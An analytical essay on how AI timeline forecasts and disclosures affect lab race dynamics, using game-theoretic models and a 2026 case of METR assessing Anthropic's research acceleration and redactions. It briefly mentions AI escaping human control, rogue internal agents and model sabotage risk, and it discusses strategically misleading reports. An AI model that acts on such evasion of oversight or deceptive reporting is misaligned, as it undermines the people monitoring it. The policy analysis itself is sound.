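A forecast's precision matters even when its median stays the same. Suppose one forecast spreads the arrival of AGI evenly over the nine years from 2027 to 2035, and another spreads it evenly over only 2030 to 2032. Both have a median of mid-2031. Suppose also that rivals stop restraining themselves once the chance of arrival in the coming year passes one in four, as in the example based on the RAND model. Under the vague forecast, that chance starts at 11% and, if AGI has still not arrived, passes one in four only in 2033. Under the precise one, it is zero until 2030 and then jumps to one in three. Under the vague forecast, people therefore have more reason to prepare at once, because AGI might arrive next year,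 and rivals have less reason to race.

Forecasts often lose precision as they spread. *AI 2027* is named for the year its authors thought most likely when they published, but their medians were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median was 2028, that others on the team had medians as late as the early 2030s, and that readers might treat the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case. The pseudonymous critic titotal objected that the models behind the dates assumed ever-faster progress, which produced early dates almost regardless of the starting point. That criticism concerns how much confidence the forecast deserved, and it would not show that publishing the scenario sped up the race.

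Warning labs about danger can reverse the effect of a short timeline. In the Careful/Rush game, two labs that learn only that the prize is near both rush. If they also learn that both will lose 3 when either rushes, they can both stay careful, as long as each trusts the other to do so.

The warning works only if the labs believe it. If they accept the date but think the danger has only a 50% chance of being real, they expect a loss of 1.5. A lab that rushes alone then expects 4.5, more than the 4 from mutual care, so restraint fails again. METR's measurements support the claim that AI is advancing quickly, but the claim that developers won't be able to control it needs separate evidence. A forecaster who makes both claims but gives evidence only for rapid progress may convince labs only that the prize is near.

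Who would suffer also matters. *Situational Awareness* warned that losing control of AI could be catastrophic, but called control a solvable problem and stressed the advantage the winning country would gain. If the main danger is that the wrong country wins, labs fear losing more and have more reason to cut precautions, as they do when enmity is higher in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Rendall and colleagues emphasise that no country would win if AI escaped human control. That danger gives every side a reason to hold back, provided each believes the others face it too.

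Readers can accept both dangers and still disagree about which is worse. US Vice-President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first and partly because he thinks developers can build it safely.

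### When a long forecast misleads

Forecasting a distant date is not always the cautious choice. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. According to Longterm Wiki, some newspapers then exaggerated how much the group's view had changed by comparing its old most likely years with its new medians. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. Another update followed in November, less than three months later. Nobody yet knows which forecast will prove more accurate, but a government that had waited because of the longer one would have lost most of a year.

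A timeline forecast that is too long can keep labs careful if they all believe it. In the Careful/Rush game, if the prize is near but both labs think it is far, they stay careful and get 4 each. But if Lab A has private evidence that the prize is near, it rushes and gets 6, while Lab B, still trusting the public forecast, gets 0. The government in the earlier example loses 10, when preparing would have limited its loss to 2. Reassuring forecasts are therefore most misleading when developers know more than the public.

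Timeline forecasts can also lead people to share too much. Bostrom's 2017 paper suggests that openness about algorithms and code does less harm while advanced AI is far off, because the information would probably spread before the final stage of the race anyway. A lab that followed this reasoning but relied on a forecast that was ten years too late could give its rivals methods that would still be useful in the final stage, and it could not take them back when the forecast changed.

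## Decide what to release, to whom and when

Nobody can take back a published forecast, so a group should settle how it will handle a result before the result is known. It can also brief some people and not others, publish a conclusion without the evidence, or wait. The earlier checks fit into one procedure:

1. Name everyone who would learn the news, including those who would hear it second-hand.
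2. Write down what each of them already believes, and the evidence for thinking so.
3. List what each could do differently, such as race, cut tests, negotiate, sabotage a rival or pass a law.
4. For each result the work might produce, estimate what those actions would gain or cost, including for people outside the race.
5. Choose the audience, the level of detail and the date, and note which facts would change the choice.

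The Careful/Rush game with a government shows how the steps combine. The government can give up 2 to prepare, and otherwise loses 10 if the prize is near. The table adds up the expected payoffs of the government and both labs, counting each equally.

| Policy | Chance the prize is near: 50% | Chance the prize is near: 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 6 | −0.2 |
| Secret briefing for the government | 7 | 0 |
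| Briefing leaks to one lab | 6 | 0.4 |
| Publication | 4 | 0.8 |

At even odds, the secret briefing is best unless its chance of leaking to both labs is more than one in three. At 90%, the labs are already racing, so even a leak does some good, and publication is the best of the four options.

With these payoffs, publishing is better than staying silent when the labs and the government put the chance below 25% or above 80%. This assumes that between 67% and 80% one lab rushes and the other stays careful. Below 25%, the government is unprepared and the labs have little to lose, because the forecast will rarely be "near". Between 25% and 80%, the government is already preparing and the labs' restraint is worth protecting. A group that isn't sure which range applies would do better to find out what the labs believe than to refine its forecast.

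The labs can also learn the result of a secret briefing by watching the government, if it visibly prepares only when the prize is near.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR had to settle the same questions in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October, it placed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

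METR's 1.9-fold estimate of the acceleration since October 2025 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The estimate's 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

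Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been understated, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Most of the team still judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

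METR could publish all of this, but not key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, but METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

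Anthropic has been more open about other subjects. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk of their internal AI agents going rogue. They redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. This suggests labs find it easier to be open about dangers than about how they are speeding up.

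### Who learned what from the assessment

Anthropic had already published several easily confused measures of its pace. It reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The twelvefold speedup that its staff reported to METR came from Slack polls answered with emoji. In its public Risk Report in August, the company said AI had sped up its research less than twofold, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

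| Measure | Increase | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 8 times | Quality, and whether the code mattered |
| Staff estimates of their own speed | About 12 times | Waiting for experiments and training runs |
| Growth of capability scores | 1.9 times | Tasks that are hard to specify or grade |

The figures can all be roughly right, as Cotra shows. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If each used to supply half of the progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving software takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up ninefold, the square of three. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the speedup in labour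 that Anthropic needs today at about tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty. Readers would expect AI to arrive far sooner if a lab published only the twelvefold figure than if it published only the 1.9.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that many outside researchers shortened their timelines after the assessment, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz changed his own view only slightly, because people inside the labs had been saying for some time that their private information was alarming.

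The leading rivals probably learned less from the headline. They have their own internal models and staff, and several of their leaders had endorsed pacing two months earlier. If they were already racing because they believed AGI was near, they resemble the labs in the 90% column, and publishing the overall pace was the right choice. Publishing the redacted estimates of algorithmic progress would have been riskier, since a rival could use them to decide where to put its own researchers.

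This judgment would change if a serious competitor had doubted that AI could speed up AI research at all. That lab would learn from METR's finding that the goal is feasible, which in Hussain's model can raise effort several times over. A well-funded laggard might respond by moving chips from serving customers to its own research. Nobody has published evidence of what such laggards believed in October, so the case for releasing the headline finding depends partly on a guess.

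### Open evidence or protected methods

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, made a general case for openness six weeks before it was published. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of auditing AI companies, because they make few claims about losing control of AI that are precise enough to audit. Cotra thinks investigators should first produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that readers can form their own views instead of trusting the investigators' judgment.

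Publishing safety evidence would create common knowledge among the companies. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to exchange details in private, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from publications. Openness would also let outside scientists take part. They would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than employees do from going faster, so they would probably favour standards that give more weight to safety. Published evidence would also let people judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones.

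METR's earlier work shows why the last point matters. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had since appeared. It found that Anthropic's staff survey was too small and too coarse to show much, and that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". A reader who saw only the verdict could not have known that Anthropic's stated reasons did not support it.

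The fact behind Cotra's first benefit is also a reason to withhold information. If labs learn from each other through publication, they learn how to make AI more capable as well as safer. Bostrom objected to sharing algorithms for a similar reason. A government can respond to the news that progress has doubled without knowing which training trick was responsible, but a rival lab benefits mostly from knowing the trick.

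Cotra accepts that investigators will have to leave some things out. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it explained its methods but left out its prompts and code. Cotra thinks a careful reader could still interpret the evidence about as well as she could.

The disagreement is mainly about evidence that would help outsiders check a conclusion but could also help competitors. According to Cotra, the redacted material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI causes most of the current acceleration. A government needs those reasons to judge whether the acceleration will continue, but they may also show rivals how to produce it. Putting such evidence in a sealed report to officials or a second evaluator lets more people check the conclusion without teaching competitors.

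Another option is to delay publication. Suppose a rival has an even chance of finding a method independently in any six months. After a year, there is a 75% chance that the rival has already found it and would learn nothing new from its publication. Evidence about pace goes out of date much faster because labs release several models a year, so it makes sense to publish that evidence immediately and the methods later. Anthropic could have attached an expiry date to each redaction.

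### Reporting in broad categories

A group can also choose how finely to report its result. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) studies someone who designs a test, must report whatever it finds, and wants to influence a rational audience. In its main example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. If the prosecutor's investigation flags every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones, half of those flagged are guilty. The judge therefore convicts everyone flagged, which is 60% of all defendants, despite knowing how the investigation works.

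The same method can calm a race. In the Careful/Rush game with a 90% chance that the prize is near, each lab's average payoff is 0.9 under silence, when both rush, and 1.3 under full disclosure. A forecaster could instead announce in advance that it will issue a calm report whenever the prize is far and in two-ninths of the cases where it is near, and an alarming report in the remaining near cases.

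The calm report then appears in 30% of all cases: 10% where the prize is far and 20% where it is near. A lab that reads it puts the chance of "near" at two-thirds, which is just low enough for it to stay careful if its rival does. Each lab gets 4 after a calm report and 1 after an alarming one, for an average of 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9. No other rule for public reports does better in this game. The labs know that the calm report is often issued when the prize is near, but they cannot tell in which cases.

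The rule works only if the labs trust the forecaster to follow it. Once the forecaster finds that the prize is near, it would always prefer to issue the calm report, because the labs get 4 instead of 1 if they believe it. If the labs expect the forecaster to do this, they learn nothing from the calm report, so they go back to rushing and get 0.9. The forecaster therefore needs to publish the rule before it knows the result and let an outsider confirm that it followed the rule.

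A lab whose belief is exactly two-thirds is also indifferent between staying careful and rushing when its rival is careful. Issuing the calm report in one-fifth of near cases instead of two-ninths would remove this indifference and lower the average only to 1.84. Misjudging the labs' initial beliefs is more serious. If they start at 95% instead of 90%, the two-ninths rule leaves them at 81% after a calm report, so both rush and the rule achieves nothing.

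The calm report is also dishonest if it states that the prize is far, because that is false two times out of three. Suppose "near" means within four years, and the prize is three to four years away in two-ninths of near cases. A forecaster could then have the same effect on the labs, truthfully and without a random draw, by reporting only whether the prize is less than three years away.

Even a true statement can mislead people who don't know the rule. A government that understands the calm report will still prepare, because a two-thirds chance of losing 10 is much worse than losing 2 by preparing. A government that takes the report to mean that the prize is far off won't prepare. Compared with silence, its average loss then rises from 2 to 3.4, while the labs together gain 2. People might also disbelieve the next alarm from a forecaster known for such reports. These drawbacks probably rule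 out the random version for most groups, but reporting in broad categories with a published rule is ordinary and honest.

### How others read silence

Withholding information also affects beliefs. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that when a seller could prove a product's quality but doesn't, buyers assume the worst. Sellers of the best products always prove their quality. Buyers then lower their estimate of the remaining products, which gives the next-best sellers a reason to prove theirs, and so on down to the worst.

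The argument requires buyers to know that the seller has something to disclose. Suppose the two labs initially think the prize is equally likely to be near or far, and a forecasting group plans to publish only if it finds that the prize is far. If the labs assign probability w to the group having finished its work, silence raises their probability that the prize is near to 1/(2 − w). One lab starts to rush when w passes a half, and both rush when it passes three-quarters. The group can therefore suppress alarming results only while few people know about the project. A group with a known project can keep its silence uninformative by publishing nothing on the subject whatever it finds, as long as others believe this is its policy.

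Readers draw conclusions from redactions, much as Flyorov did when he noticed that American papers on fission had stopped. Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that the evidence it could not show made a stronger case for acceleration than the evidence it could. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the company's August report somewhat reassuring, but only on the assumption that Anthropic had not left out the worst. METR at least reduced the guesswork by marking which redactions mattered to its conclusions.

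### Leaks

The more people a group briefs, the more likely one of them is to pass the information to a single lab. In the Careful/Rush game, publishing a leaked forecast to restore fairness would lower the two labs' total from 7 to 5 at even odds, but raise it from 2.2 to 2.6 at 90%. A group that discovers a leak therefore has to work through the procedure again before deciding whether to tell everyone else.

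Evaluators who hold several labs' secrets are an obvious target. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense, and in May others tried to reach its internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes neither group got any sensitive information, but called the incidents near-misses and spent more on security. METR (2026) also sorts information into six levels of confidentiality to limit what any one person could leak, and only a small group within the organisation can see the most sensitive information.

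### When people lean too heavily on a public number

Published figures can also do harm by getting more attention than they deserve. In Morris and Shin's 2002 model, each person wants to be right about some fact but also wants to match what others do. A public signal helps with both aims, because everyone knows that everyone else has seen it. Let α be the precision of the public signal, β the precision of each person's private information, and r the weight people place on matching each other. People then give the public signal a weight of

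α / [α + (1 − r)β]

although its accuracy justifies only α/(α + β). The table shows the effect when r is 0.75. The last column compares people's average squared error with what it would be if nobody published anything.

| Precision of public signal relative to private | Weight it deserves | Weight it gets | Error compared with no publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 29% | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 1.00 |
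| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.68 |

In a 2006 reply, Lars Svensson accepted the mathematics but argued that the model mostly favours openness. Making a public signal slightly more precise does harm only if the signal is less than an eighth as precise as private information, and only if people care more about matching each other than about being right. Svensson thought these conditions unlikely to hold for central banks, which usually know at least as much about the economy as private forecasters.

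Outside forecasters of AI are in a weaker position than central banks, because the labs know things the forecasters don't. METR's access puts its figure somewhere in between. Investors and officials have little private information, so even a rough public estimate would probably help them. The danger is that "twice as fast" circulates without the range of 1.1 to 2.9, and that a lab's backers act on it because they expect other investors to. Publishing the range in the same sentence as the estimate is easy and gives nobody a method to copy.

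### Race risk as an excuse

A company that may withhold anything useful to its rivals can also use that reason to hide what embarrasses it. One check is to ask what a competitor could build, or build sooner, with the information. The difference in wording between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report fails that check. According to Brinsa, the public version stated that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

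Those words would not have helped a rival train a better model, but they mattered for oversight. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI, and Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Nothing in the record shows that Anthropic chose its wording to avoid that conclusion, but outsiders could not have checked at the time.

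Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. Such figures reveal something about a company's pace, but they would also show whether it uses as much computing for safety as it implies. A third party could report whether safety's share was above a promised level without disclosing the exact figure.

Anthropic has voluntarily disclosed some embarrassing failures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the company does this partly to prompt other developers to look for the same failures. But Anthropic redacted another incident entirely, even though its model Claude, which had read the account, judged it important and thought the company could publish it in some form.

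Companies have a harder time using the excuse for withholding information when a reviewer can compare both versions of a document. Anthropic gave METR (2025) the redacted and unredacted drafts of an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by its models. This check depends on the reviewer's independence, and METR acknowledged in November that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one member of its team had received and turned down a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work. Mowshowitz, who thought it acceptable to allow the redactions in order to get the assessment at all, wants Congress to subpoena the full version. If Congress kept it secret, legislators could judge Anthropic's reasons for the redactions without its rivals seeing the evidence.
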